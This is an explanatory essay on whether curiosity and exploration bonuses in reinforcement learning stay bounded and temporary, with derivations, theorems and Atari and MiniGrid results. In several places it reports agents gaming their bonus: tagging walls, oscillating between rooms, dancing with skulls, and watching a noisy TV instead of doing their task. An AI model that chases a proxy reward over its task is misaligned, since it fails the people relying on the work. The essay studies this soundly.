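# Do exploration bonuses fade? The case that curiosity rewards stay bounded and temporary

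## What exploration bonuses are and what the sceptical case claims

An exploration bonus is an extra reward that a reinforcement-learning system earns for reaching unfamiliar situations or meeting events it failed to predict. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Researchers add a bonus because the score alone often gives the program too little to learn from. They usually describe these bonuses in psychological terms, such as "curiosity" and "intrinsic motivation", and some people worry that the terms are accurate and that a capable system trained this way would come to seek novelty for its own sake. Sceptics reply that the bonus is small and temporary, and that it only helps the system search. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

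### Why random action fails when reward is rare

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent observes the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, because the algorithm multiplies a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Yuan (2022) explains in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with γ = 0 maximises only its next reward, while one with γ near 1 is farsighted. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value.

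The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses a series of trapped chambers and collects keys and treasure. The state is the picture on the screen, the actions are joystick moves, and the reward is the gain in score. The first reward is a key in the first room. To reach it, the player must climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of those five feats. If a randomly acting agent managed each one time in ten, it would get the key one time in 100,000. They put the actual rate for uniformly random play at about one reward per half a million steps.

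Researchers call this sparse reward, and it gives the learning algorithm little to learn from. Many standard methods explore by acting at random some of the time. An ε-greedy policy, for instance, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. If a random action happens to earn a reward, training makes that action more likely, but training has nothing to reinforce if no action ever earns one.

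Salimans and Chen use a toy problem, the blind cliff walk, to show how badly random exploration scales. The agent starts at one end of a row of N states, and the only reward is at the other end. One of its two actions moves it forward, and the other drops it off the cliff and back to the start. Random play needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the reward, which is about a thousand steps for ten states and about a billion for thirty. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) uses a problem with only N² states in which random "dithering" still needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially in N. That problem is still used as a benchmark, for example in *EUBRL* (2025).

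Exploration can also be made easier without a bonus. Salimans and Chen started their agent near the end of a recorded human game and moved the starting point back as it learned. This cut the time needed to learn the cliff walk from exponential to quadratic and produced a score of 74,500 in Montezuma's Revenge. Their method needs a demonstration and a simulator that can restart from any chosen moment, and much of the appeal of a bonus is that it needs neither.

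### The combined reward

The usual recipe replaces the task reward with a sum:

r = e + β · i

Here e is the task reward (also called extrinsic reward), which encodes what the designer wants done. The system computes i, the exploration bonus (also called intrinsic reward), from the agent's own experience, and β is the bonus weight. Some authors include β in the bonus and write r = e + i.

In practice, the curiosity bonus can make up most of an agent's total reward. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes the task reward in its set-up as mostly, if not always, zero. In one test, an agent in a nine-room map from the game Doom receives +1 for finding a vest and nothing for anything else. From the farthest room, even an optimal policy needs about 350 steps to reach the vest. Until the agent first finds it, the bonus is its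 entire reward, however small β is.

Adding a bonus can also change which policy is best. Yuan notes that an extra reward provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged if it depends only on the difference in a "potential" between successive states. Exploration bonuses need not have that form.

### The main families of bonus

Count-based bonuses fall with the number of times the agent has visited a state, typically as β/√N. The square root comes from statistics, since the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks at that rate as observations accumulate. The trouble is that in a large environment almost every state is new, so the raw count is nearly always zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got round this with the pseudo-count. They train a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen image, and look at how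 far one more sighting of an image raises its probability, from ρ to ρ′. The pseudo-count is then

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing an image raises its estimated probability from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,001, the formula gives a count of exactly 1, as if the agent had seen the image once before. An image that resembles familiar ones gets a positive count even the first time it appears. With β = 0.05, their agent learned within 50 million frames to travel consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Even so, *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes count-based methods as principled but not the dominant approach in practice.

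Prediction-error bonuses reward the agent for outcomes it predicts poorly. Pathak and colleagues train a network to predict what follows from the agent's action, and the bonus is the squared error of that prediction. The network predicts only features that help to infer the agent's own actions, which should filter out irrelevant motion such as leaves in a breeze. If it predicted raw pixels, an agent watching the leaves would collect a bonus forever. Random network distillation, a later variant, trains the predictor to imitate a fixed, randomly initialised network.

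Information-gain bonuses reward an agent for changing its beliefs. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the world and updates it after each observation. The bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, which measures how much they differ. Information gain is therefore different from surprise. If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, it still can't predict each toss, so it keeps receiving a prediction-error bonus. But its information gain is zero because it learns nothing from the tosses. Bellemare and colleagues say that the exact information gain is often impractical to compute for complex models.

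Learning-progress bonuses target the same thing more directly by rewarding the drop in prediction error between one observation and the next. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure this drop. Linke, Ady and colleagues later compared 14 intrinsic rewards in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (2019), using a deliberately tiny problem with a single state and several drifting quantities to predict. Rewards based on the amount of learning worked well there, provided that each predictor slowed its own learning when no progress was possible. Their agent had no task reward, whereas most of the recent work they survey uses intrinsic reward as a bonus on a single task. The sceptical case is mainly about that use.

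### The worry

The concern is that an agent rewarded for novelty may come to seek it at the expense of its task, or of safety. Agents have neglected their tasks in this way in experiments. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that earned a bonus for prediction errors while searching a maze for a valuable item. It also had a laser-like gadget that was useless for the search. The agent spent its time tagging walls with the gadget, because it could not predict the result well and so kept earning the bonus. Savinov and Lillicrap were promoting a rival method, so they had reason to show this one at its worst. But Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, report something similar in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next state oscillated between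 two rooms and averaged 400 points, against 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

Seeking novelty can also serve the task. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* describes agents trained on curiosity alone. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, because new levels contained things it could not yet predict. In Pong, the two-paddle tennis game, the agent tried to prolong the game rather than win it. Whether the same kind of bonus served a game's objective depended on where in the game unpredictable things occurred.

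Evidence for the safety half is thinner. The closest is a behaviour that Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once their agent had collected all the task reward it knew how to get reliably, it often kept interacting with hazards, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. If so, the problem is fairly general, because careful behaviour keeps dangerous states rare, and a novelty bonus rewards rare states. But the set-up also gave the agent little reason to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues deliberately let the expected bonus continue past "game over", so dying did not end that stream of reward, and by that stage the agent had little task reward left to lose. A designer who cared about survival could make the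 agent lose more reward when it dies.

### The four claims

The sceptical case says that none of this amounts to much in the long run. It makes four claims, and each of them can be true or false without the others:

1. The bonus shrinks as the agent learns, because familiar things stop paying.
2. The bonus is small beside the task reward, or the designer anneals it, which means lowering β on a schedule during training.
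3. The bonus works as a search heuristic. It helps the agent find the task reward and does not become a final goal, something the trained agent pursues for its own sake.
4. All of this still holds for capable agents, and in open worlds where new things keep turning up.

The claim that exploration bonuses shrink has real support. Burda and colleagues say their own bonus disappears over time, and they treat it as a stepping stone to nearby new states. But only some designs shrink, and many researchers regard the shrinking as a fault. Yuan lists "vanishing intrinsic rewards" among the drawbacks of existing methods, and some newer bonuses are designed to persist.

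A shrinking bonus can still dominate when the task reward is zero, because any positive bonus is larger than that. A bonus can also fade only because the training method scales it down. Yuan describes a method that multiplies the bonus by a weight λ₀(1 − κ)^t, where t counts time steps and κ is a fixed decay rate. This weight approaches zero as t increases, whether or not the agent has finished learning. Even if a bonus falls to zero by the end of training, it has still shaped what the agent did early on.

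The random network distillation runs illustrate the claim about search well. According to OpenAI, curiosity led the agent to new rooms and new ways of scoring, and the task reward then drove it to revisit those rooms later in training. Sceptics have this division of labour in mind, but the example comes from a game whose first level has 24 rooms. Greater capability could make the bonus fade faster or last longer. A better predictor exhausts the novelty of a fixed world sooner, but a more able agent can also reach more of an unbounded world.

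### Reward, motive and behaviour

Much of the disagreement comes from running together a bonus in the reward function, a motive in the trained agent, and exploratory behaviour.

The bonus is part of the training apparatus. In the system that Pathak and colleagues built, one component computes the bonus and another, the policy network, turns the last four frames of the game into an action. The training algorithm uses the summed reward to adjust the policy's parameters. After training, the designer can delete the bonus component without changing how the policy acts. So we can infer little from a zero bonus after training about what the policy has learned to do. If the agent has a motive, it is a stable tendency in the policy to steer towards some outcome, including in situations that never came up in training.

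Exploratory behaviour is what an observer sees, and it can occur without either of the other two. An ε-greedy agent tries odd actions because its rule sometimes picks one at random. A gambler who samples several slot machines to find out which pays best is also exploring, but only to make money. This is instrumental exploration, and it stops when the information is no longer worth its cost. An agent can also receive a bonus without exploring. In a thought experiment that Savinov and Lillicrap retell, an agent in a maze finds a television whose remote control switches to a random channel. The agent earns a bonus for each unpredictable switch, so it keeps changing channels and never sees the rest of the maze.

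The skull-dancing agent shows how hard it is to infer a motive from behaviour. Its training still included the bonus, so it may have been doing what earned reward at the time. It may have acquired a narrow habit about skulls and bridges, or a general tendency to seek rare events that would carry over to other games. All three would look the same on screen. To tell them apart, researchers would have to freeze the policy and test it in a new environment where seeking novelty reduces its task reward. They can use training logs to check whether the bonus shrinks and whether the task reward outweighs it, but they need this kind of experiment to test the claim that novelty does not become a final goal.

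## What "bounded" and "transient" can mean

Sceptics describe exploration bonuses as bounded or transient, and each word can stand for several different mathematical properties. Four of them matter here:

- A bonus is capped if it never pays more than some fixed amount on a single step.
- It fades if the payment for returning to the same state tends to zero as visits accumulate.
- Its average vanishes if the total paid so far, divided by the number of steps so far, tends to zero.
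- Its total is finite if everything it could pay over an unlimited lifetime adds up to less than some fixed number.

A cap alone does not make a bonus temporary, since a bonus of 0.5 on every step forever is capped. A finite total is a much stronger condition, because bonuses can only add up to a finite number if they shrink to zero, and then their average does too. Fading and a vanishing average are stronger conditions than a cap but weaker than a finite total. A bonus that fades for each state is only guaranteed to have a vanishing average if the number of states is fixed. If the agent can keep finding new states, it can collect a first-visit bonus at every step even though the bonus for each state fades.

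Bellemare and colleagues trained an Atari agent with a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count. The 0.01 caps the bonus at 0.5 per step, which it reaches when the pseudo-count is zero. If the agent discounts later rewards, a cap also limits the total value of all future bonuses. *Goal Hijacking*, an undated blog post about agents that neglect their task for the bonus, gives this limit as the largest bonus per step divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the Atari agent's future bonuses could be worth at most 50 in total. A bonus that stayed at 0.5 forever would have the same limit, so the limit is not evidence that the bonus fades.

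### Adding up β/√n

The standard count-based bonus for the nth visit to a state is β/√n. It never exceeds β, its value on the first visit, and it fades to β/10 by the hundredth visit and β/100 by the ten-thousandth.

The total takes one step of algebra. The difference √n − √(n−1) equals 1/(√n + √(n−1)), which is at least 1/(2√n). So 1/√n is at most 2(√n − √(n−1)). When we add this up over N visits, the intermediate roots cancel and leave

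β(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N) ≤ 2β√N

A similar argument shows that the sum is at least 2β(√(N+1) − 1), so it grows without limit. A million visits to one state give a total bonus of about 2,000β.

Now suppose that the agent spends T steps in a world of K states. Because the square root flattens out, the agent collects most by dividing its time equally, with T/K visits to each state. The total is then at most K · 2β√(T/K), which simplifies to

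total bonus ≤ 2β√(KT)

Dividing by T gives an average of at most 2β√(K/T) per step, and this tends to zero as T grows.

With K = 100 states, T = 1,000,000 steps and β = 1, the agent can collect a total bonus of at most 20,000, or 0.02 per step. An agent that divides its time equally among the states comes within one per cent of that limit. Over 100 million steps, the limit on the average falls to 0.002 while the limit on the total rises to 200,000. The standard bonus is therefore capped and fades, and in a fixed world its average goes to zero, but its total over an endless run is infinite.

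### Which bonuses have a finite total

A novelty bonus of the form β/n^p, where n is the visit count, has a finite total only when p is greater than 1. *Goal Hijacking* recommends that the bonus decay with the visit count on the ground that this makes its total finite, but that is wrong for the most common count-based bonus, even in a world with a single state. The table shows the bonus from one state when β = 1.

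| Bonus on the nth visit | The millionth visit pays | Total after a million visits | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | infinite |
| 1/√n | 0.001 | about 1,999 | infinite |
| 1/n | 0.000001 | about 14.4 | infinite |
| 1/n² | 0.000000000001 | about 1.64 | about 1.64 |

The total in the 1/n row is infinite because each doubling of the visit count adds at least a half. Between visit N and visit 2N the agent makes N visits, and each gives a bonus of at least 1/(2N). More generally, any bonus that only decreases with the count must fall faster than 1/n for its total to be finite.

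The distinction matters when a bonus competes with a reward that the agent can earn only once. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount future rewards must choose between a single reward of 100 and staying in one familiar state. With a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit, the total bonus for staying exceeds 100 after about 2,600 steps, but with a bonus of 1/n² the total never reaches 100.

Even with the correction, the post partly achieves its aim of stopping agents from collecting endless reward from a limited set of states, because doing so becomes less and less worthwhile as the average bonus shrinks toward zero. The post also assumes that the agent discounts future reward. That makes the total finite, but it would do so even if the bonus never decayed.

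### When the agent goes back to its task

Suppose a place gives Δ less task reward per step than the agent's usual work, where the bonus has already worn off. If the agent compares only immediate rewards, it stays while the bonus β/√n is greater than Δ and leaves once its visits exceed (β/Δ)². With β = 1 and Δ = 0.1, that is 100 visits. Halving Δ to 0.05 raises the number to 400.

Each such place distracts the agent for only a hundred steps, but a world with a million of them can distract it for 100 million steps. The designer loses up to Δ · (β/Δ)² = β²/Δ in task reward per stay, which in this example is 10 units per place and 10 million over all of them.

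An agent that looks further ahead compares totals instead of single payoffs, and here the 2β√(KT) limit is useful. Suppose that one policy earns d more task reward per step than another. Over H steps the other policy can make up at most 2β√(KH) in bonus. So the first policy comes out ahead whenever dH is greater than 2β√(KH), which means whenever

H > 4β²K/d²

For 100 states, β = 1 and d = 0.1, this is 40,000 steps. In a fixed world, every policy's average bonus tends to zero, so an agent that maximised its long-run average reward would rank policies by task reward alone.

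I think this is the clearest mathematical support for the sceptical case, but it requires that the number of states stay fixed and that d be greater than zero. Until the agent finds some task reward, d is zero, so no horizon is long enough.

Discounting weakens the argument too. At γ = 0.99, rewards more than a few hundred steps away have little effect on the agent's choices, so it responds to the bonuses within reach now. If it has visited every state at least n times, its discounted future bonuses add up to at most β/((1 − γ)√n). With β = 1, it needs 10,000 visits to every state before that bound falls to 1.

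### The guarantee for MBIE-EB

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, proved that an agent paid a β/√n bonus can still end up doing its task well. A Markov decision process is the standard formal model of an environment, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Their algorithm is called MBIE-EB, for Model-based Interval Estimation with Exploration Bonus. For every pair of a state s and an action a, it records the average reward R̂, how often each next state followed (T̂), and the number of tries n. It then gives each pair a value:

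Q̃(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q̃(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a)

The first term is the average reward so far. The middle term is the discounted value of acting as well as possible from the next state s′, averaged over the next states the agent has seen. The last term is the bonus. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest value.

The proof depends on Q̃ being optimistic, so Strehl and Littman set β high enough that, with high probability, Q̃ never falls below the true value of an action. If the plan stays among pairs the agent has tried many times, the agent's model is accurate there and the plan is close to optimal. Otherwise the plan has a real chance of reaching a pair the agent barely knows, and trying that pair improves the model. The agent can learn this way only a limited number of times, because there are finitely many pairs and each becomes well known after m tries.

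The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the best possible on all but roughly

|S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. "Best possible" refers to the task reward alone, so the theorem bears directly on the sceptical case. Researchers call an algorithm with a polynomial limit of this kind PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) points out that later algorithms have better guarantees, but the method is still in use: *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) builds a new algorithm on it.

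The limit is very loose. With 100 states, four actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives about 40 trillion steps, and doubling the number of states quadruples it. This is a worst case, and Strehl and Littman expected better in practice. The theorem also limits how many bad steps the agent takes without limiting when it takes them, which is a weaker kind of transience than the word suggests. An agent can act almost optimally for a very long time, reach a new part of its environment, and start exploring again. Strehl and Littman regard this as unavoidable, since some parts of an environment may take arbitrarily long to reach.

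The guarantee also doesn't need the bonus to reach zero. In the version they analysed, the agent ignores any data from a state-action pair after the first m tries, so the bonus stays at β/√m from then on. They chose m so that the remaining bonus, summed over the discounted future, is small compared with ε. They froze the bonus mainly to make the proof work, and they got better experimental results with m very large or infinite.

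The bonus also starts out far larger than any task reward. The formula is β = (1/(1 − γ))√(ln(2|S||A|m/δ)/2). For the same 100-state world, with m at 100 million and δ = 0.05, β is about 37, while no task reward exceeds 1. The agent returns to its task because the bonus shrinks.

### The price of a finite total

A designer who wants a finite total could use a bonus that decays faster, such as β/n². But Kolter and Ng (2009) proved in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* that no algorithm can be PAC-MDP if its bonus is at most β/n^p with p greater than 1/2. For any such bonus, there is an environment in which the agent, with probability above 0.15, falls short of the best policy by a fixed margin on an unlimited number of steps.

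Their example has two slot machines. One pays out at random, and the other pays a known fixed amount slightly below the first one's average. If the agent has bad luck on the random machine, it will underestimate what that machine pays. After n pulls, the error in its estimate is typically around 1/√n. A bonus that shrinks at the same rate can stay large enough to cover the error and get the agent to try the machine again. If the bonus shrinks faster, the agent may settle on the worse machine and never correct its mistake, because it no longer pulls the better one.

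A count-based bonus with a finite total gives up this kind of guarantee, which may be worthwhile. Kolter and Ng propose a bonus of β/(1 + n), which leads to much less exploration. They prove that, on all but a polynomial number of steps, their agent comes close to what an ideal Bayesian agent with the same prior beliefs would do, though it may never find the best policy for its actual environment. Even their bonus would have an infinite total if the counts kept rising. The slow fade of count-based bonuses therefore has a purpose, because a bonus that fades too quickly can't be relied on to correct early mistakes.

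### Pseudo-counts

All of this assumes exact visit counts, which are nearly always zero in a large environment. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that all unvisited states then have the same bonus. The 2β√(KT) limit also stops being useful once K is more than a quarter of T, because it is then higher than βT, the total the agent would collect if every step brought a new state.

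Pseudo-counts let similar states share their counts, which effectively makes K smaller. The formula in the previous section comes from treating the density model's probabilities as frequencies. An image's probability is ρ = N̂/n̂ before one more sighting and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1) afterwards, where n̂ is the corresponding total count. Solving these two equations gives N̂.

Bellemare and colleagues tested how well pseudo-counts track real counts in Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They used a fixed routine that waited for 250,000 frames, pressed "up" for 250,000 frames, and then repeated both. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time the chicken got there, and then grew on average in proportion to the real count. It was only a fraction of the real count, though, and it rose slightly even while the chicken was standing still, because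 that scene looks partly like the one at the far side. If the pseudo-count were a hundredth of the real count, every bonus would be ten times as large as the real count implies, but it would still fade at the same rate.

Whether the pseudo-count keeps growing depends on how the density model learns. Bellemare and colleagues consider a model that moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards each new observation. If α is 1/n at the nth observation, the model records frequencies, and the pseudo-count equals the real count. If α shrinks more slowly, as n^(−2/3), the pseudo-count falls further and further behind the real count.

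A model with a constant learning rate α is worse still, because its pseudo-count, N̂ = ρ(1 − α)/α, stops growing once ρ settles. With α = 0.01, an image that makes up a tenth of the agent's experience gets a pseudo-count of about 10 and a bonus of about 0.32β, however many million times the agent sees it. A bonus that looks count-based may therefore fail to fade because of the model's learning rate.

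*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) repeats the proportionality result and the warning that it holds only under certain assumptions. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, describes pseudo-counts as hard to approximate in practice, partly because they need a powerful density model that updates after every observation. A claim that a pseudo-count bonus faded in a particular training run needs support from the logged values.

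### Why information gain has a limit

Information gain is the main bonus that can have a finite total for a principled reason. The limit comes from entropy, which measures how uncertain the agent is. An agent that thinks 16 possible worlds are equally likely has an entropy of 4 bits, because four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right one. The expected information gain from an observation equals the expected fall in entropy. Over a lifetime those falls add up to the entropy at the start minus the entropy that remains:

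expected total information gain = H(prior) − expected H(final beliefs) ≤ H(prior)

Entropy over a list of possible worlds can't be negative, so the agent can't expect to gain more information than it lacked at the start.

This limit applies to the expected gain, so a single run can exceed it. If an agent gives a probability of 1/1,024 to one of two worlds and then discovers that this world is the real one, it gains 10 bits, although the entropy of its prior was only about 0.01 bits. The expectation also uses the agent's own prior, so the limit may not hold for an agent whose prior is badly wrong.

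The prior's entropy has to be finite as well. If a coin's bias could be any number between 0 and 1, the agent can refine its estimate forever. Starting from a uniform prior, it expects to gain about 9 bits over the first million tosses, and about 1.7 more bits each time the number of tosses grows tenfold. The expected gain per toss shrinks, but the total grows without limit.

The total from other bonuses for changing one's beliefs can depend on the steps by which the agent learns, as well as on what it learns. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, give an example with 16 equally likely worlds. One option reveals all four unknown bits at once. The other reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Information gain gives a reward of 4 for the first option and 3 for the second. A bonus equal to the sum of the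 absolute changes in the agent's probabilities gives 1.875 for the first and 3 for the second, so the agent gets more reward from the option that teaches it less, because that option reveals the bits in smaller steps.

The entropy limit also assumes exact Bayesian updating, which large systems can't do. Viteri and colleagues mention VIME, a practical method that approximates information gain with a neural network. The proof doesn't cover such approximations, because errors in the updates may not cancel from one step to the next.

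### The alarm that may never ring

The same paper has an example in which a bonus with a vanishing average still determines what the agent does. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. On its first step, the agent chooses one of two permanent modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display stays off. In play mode, it doesn't learn this, but the display stays on. The button the agent presses determines the digit on the display, and only the digit's colour is random. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

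Inspecting provides strictly better evidence than playing. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so after inspecting, it could generate equivalent outputs itself. If it plays instead, it has no guaranteed way to learn the answer it missed, because an alarm that has been silent so far could still ring later.

Viteri and colleagues give the agent a pseudo-count bonus with β = 1 and no task reward. There are four possible observations, and the bonus for one the agent has already seen n times is 1/√(n + 1). After inspection almost every observation is the same blank, so the bonus shrinks quickly. The live display spreads the agent's experience over more of the four observations, which yields a larger bonus even though the agent learns nothing about the alarm from them. Their bounds show that an agent scored over 64 steps gets at most about 16.6 if it inspects and can get at least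 19.5 if it plays. They prove that for every scoring horizon of 64 steps or more, all policies that maximise the bonus skip the inspection. They used 64 because it was convenient for the proof, and the true threshold may be lower.

Over an unlimited lifetime the preference disappears. After H steps every policy has collected between √H and 4√H in bonuses, so as H grows, every policy's total tends to infinity and its average per step tends to zero. Inspecting and playing are therefore tied on both measures. Yet the bonus determines the agent's choice at every finite horizon of 64 steps or more.

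A steady task reward would change that. If inspecting also earned 0.1 more task reward per step, then by the 4√H limit it would earn more in total than the display at every horizon beyond 1,600 steps. A one-off reward of any size would not be enough, because the display's advantage keeps growing with the square root of H.

Information gain does better on the same machine. The prior gives a probability of one half to an alarm that never rings and halves the probability with each further tick of delay, so its entropy is 2 bits. Under any finite horizon or discount, the policies that maximise information gain are exactly the ones that inspect. But over an unlimited lifetime every policy's expected total is 2 bits, because an agent that watches a silent alarm for long enough becomes almost sure that it will never ring. Inspecting only gets the information sooner, so an agent that cared only about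 the lifetime total would have no reason to inspect.

One limitation of this result is that Viteri and colleagues built the environment to separate the different bonuses. They also disclose that AI systems contributed throughout the work, including to the proofs, though the count-bonus proof is short enough to check by hand. The more important limitation is that they studied policies that maximise the bonus exactly and trained no agents. A real training run might never find the maximising policy. It would also usually restart the machine many times and try both modes, so the training data could contain the answer even if the final policy never obtains it.

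## Prediction-error bonuses: when they fade and when they do not

A visit count never goes down, so a bonus based on exact counts has to fade. A prediction-error bonus fades only if a neural network gets better at predicting what the agent encounters, and that can fail in several ways. Most of the evidence concerns two designs: the intrinsic curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues, and random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced a year later.

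### How the two designs compute a bonus

The intrinsic curiosity module has three parts, which Oh, Kim and Kim (2024), in *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, set out step by step. An embedding network turns each observation s into a list of numbers φ(s), called its features. An inverse model takes the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training the inverse model also trains the embedding network, so the features come to describe things that the agent's actions affect. A forward model takes the current features and the action, and predicts the next features φ̂(s′). The bonus is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features:

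i = ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The forward model trains to reduce this same squared distance, while the policy's training steers the agent towards places where the distance is still large. In a finite and predictable world, the agent should eventually run out of such places.

In random network distillation (RND), a target network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, is trained to produce the same list rather than to predict what happens next. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. The numbers are arbitrary, but they give the predictor something to learn about every observation, and it tends to match them well only on observations that resemble its training data.

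Burda and colleagues illustrated this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images fixed and varying the share of the other digit. The predictor's error on new images of that digit fell as that digit's share rose. The test also addressed the objection that a very powerful training procedure might reproduce the target network exactly, which would make the bonus vanish everywhere, including in places the agent had never visited. Ordinary gradient training did not generalise that far.

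A simple model shows how fast the bonus could fade. Suppose the agent sees the same observation repeatedly, and each update closes a fraction α of the gap between predictor and target. After n updates, the bonus is (1 − α)²ⁿ of its first value. With α = 0.01, that is 13 per cent after 100 updates, and the lifetime total is only about 50 times the first bonus. The standard count-based bonus, β/√n, has an infinite total, so an ideal prediction-error bonus is more temporary. However, real networks share their weights across all observations, so an update for one observation can raise the error on another.

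### The measured decay

Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021) made the clearest measurements in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*. They trained agents for 50 million steps without task reward in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds with keys, doors, boxes and balls. Some agents trained in one kind of grid and others rotated through three. They compared several bonuses, including the curiosity module, RND, a count bonus of 1/√N, and RIDE, which rewards the agent for changing the learned features of its surroundings.

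The curiosity, RND and RIDE bonuses all decayed quickly. The count bonus fell less, and mostly in grids where many states look alike. Parisi and colleagues explain that the grids are simple and deterministic, so the networks learned them before the policies could learn to explore. The resulting policies performed almost as badly as random ones.

Their settings allow another explanation of the curiosity and RIDE curves. They trained the features to reduce the forward model's error as well as the inverse model's, with a weight of 10 on the forward error and 0.1 on the inverse. Features can lower that combined loss by becoming nearly constant, which would shrink the bonus even if the agent had learned little about the grid. RND's target is fixed, so this explanation doesn't apply to its curve.

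Other experiments also show that RND's bonus fades in a small world. In *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), agents explored a small maze without any task reward, and the RND agent reached every part of it, then stopped exploring because its rewards had vanished. Burda and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Montezuma's Revenge. Their curiosity-only agents scored best while interacting with objects, but had no incentive to continue once the interactions became repetitive, so their scores did not stay high.

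Parisi and colleagues treat the fading as a defect. They point out that if every reward is zero, every policy is optimal and the agent has no signal to learn from. They add that this is not a problem when the agent also receives a task reward, which is the setup sceptics usually have in mind.

They keep their bonus from fading by randomly resetting its counts. The bonus is 1/(N(s′) + N(c)), where N(s′) counts visits to the new state and N(c) counts how often the agent has seen the same change in its surroundings. At every step, each count has a 0.001 chance of being reset to zero. A state that makes up a tenth of the agent's experience therefore has an average count of about 100, however long training lasts, so the bonus can't die away. The resets are random because resetting at the start of every episode, as episodic bonuses do, would keep making the opening states look new.

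In one comparison, Parisi and colleagues pre-trained agents in a row of rooms with unlocked doors, then tested their policies in ten other environments without further training. Policies trained with resets succeeded 11.4 per cent of the time, against 1.7 per cent for those trained without. But a plain count bonus did better without resets when the agents had trained in three kinds of grid.

The policies trained without resets chose among the seven available actions almost evenly, with probabilities between 13.6 and 16 per cent. The bonus had disappeared, and no preference for exploring remained. This supports the sceptics only weakly, because the bonus may have disappeared before the agent had formed any habit that could persist.

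### Randomness that training can't remove

With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) states that when a bonus measures surprise in bits, even a perfect model leaves an expected bonus equal to the entropy of what happens next. The agent will therefore seek out the most random events it can find.

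The study tested the usual example, a noisy television, by adding one to a maze with a task reward and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. It compared two agents, one that predicted features from an inverse model and one that predicted random features, each with and without the television. The television drastically slowed learning for both, but if the runs went on long enough, the agents sometimes still learned to collect the task reward consistently. So a bonus that never fades can greatly slow learning without always determining the agent's final behaviour.

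The inverse model is meant to filter out such distractions, and it may work for leaves in the wind. But it offers little protection when the agent controls the TV, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out. If the screen changes only when the agent presses a button, those changes help the inverse model infer the agent's action, so training favors keeping the screen in its features.

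Randomness also explains why the agent in Montezuma's Revenge kept crossing between two rooms. Burda and colleagues had built that agent as a controlled comparison with their RND agent, changing only the predictor, which received the current screen and the action and had to predict the target network's output for the next screen. The game used "sticky actions", which replaced the agent's chosen action with its previous one a quarter of the time. At the edge of a room, it was therefore impossible to predict with certainty whether the agent's next step would take it across. If the features of the two rooms are a distance D apart and the chance of crossing is 75 per cent, the smallest possible expected error is 0.75 × 0.25 × D², or about 0.19D². The same uncertainty in the middle of a room produces a much smaller error because the possible next screens look nearly alike. Similar behaviour appeared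 in two other Atari games, Private Eye and Pitfall!.

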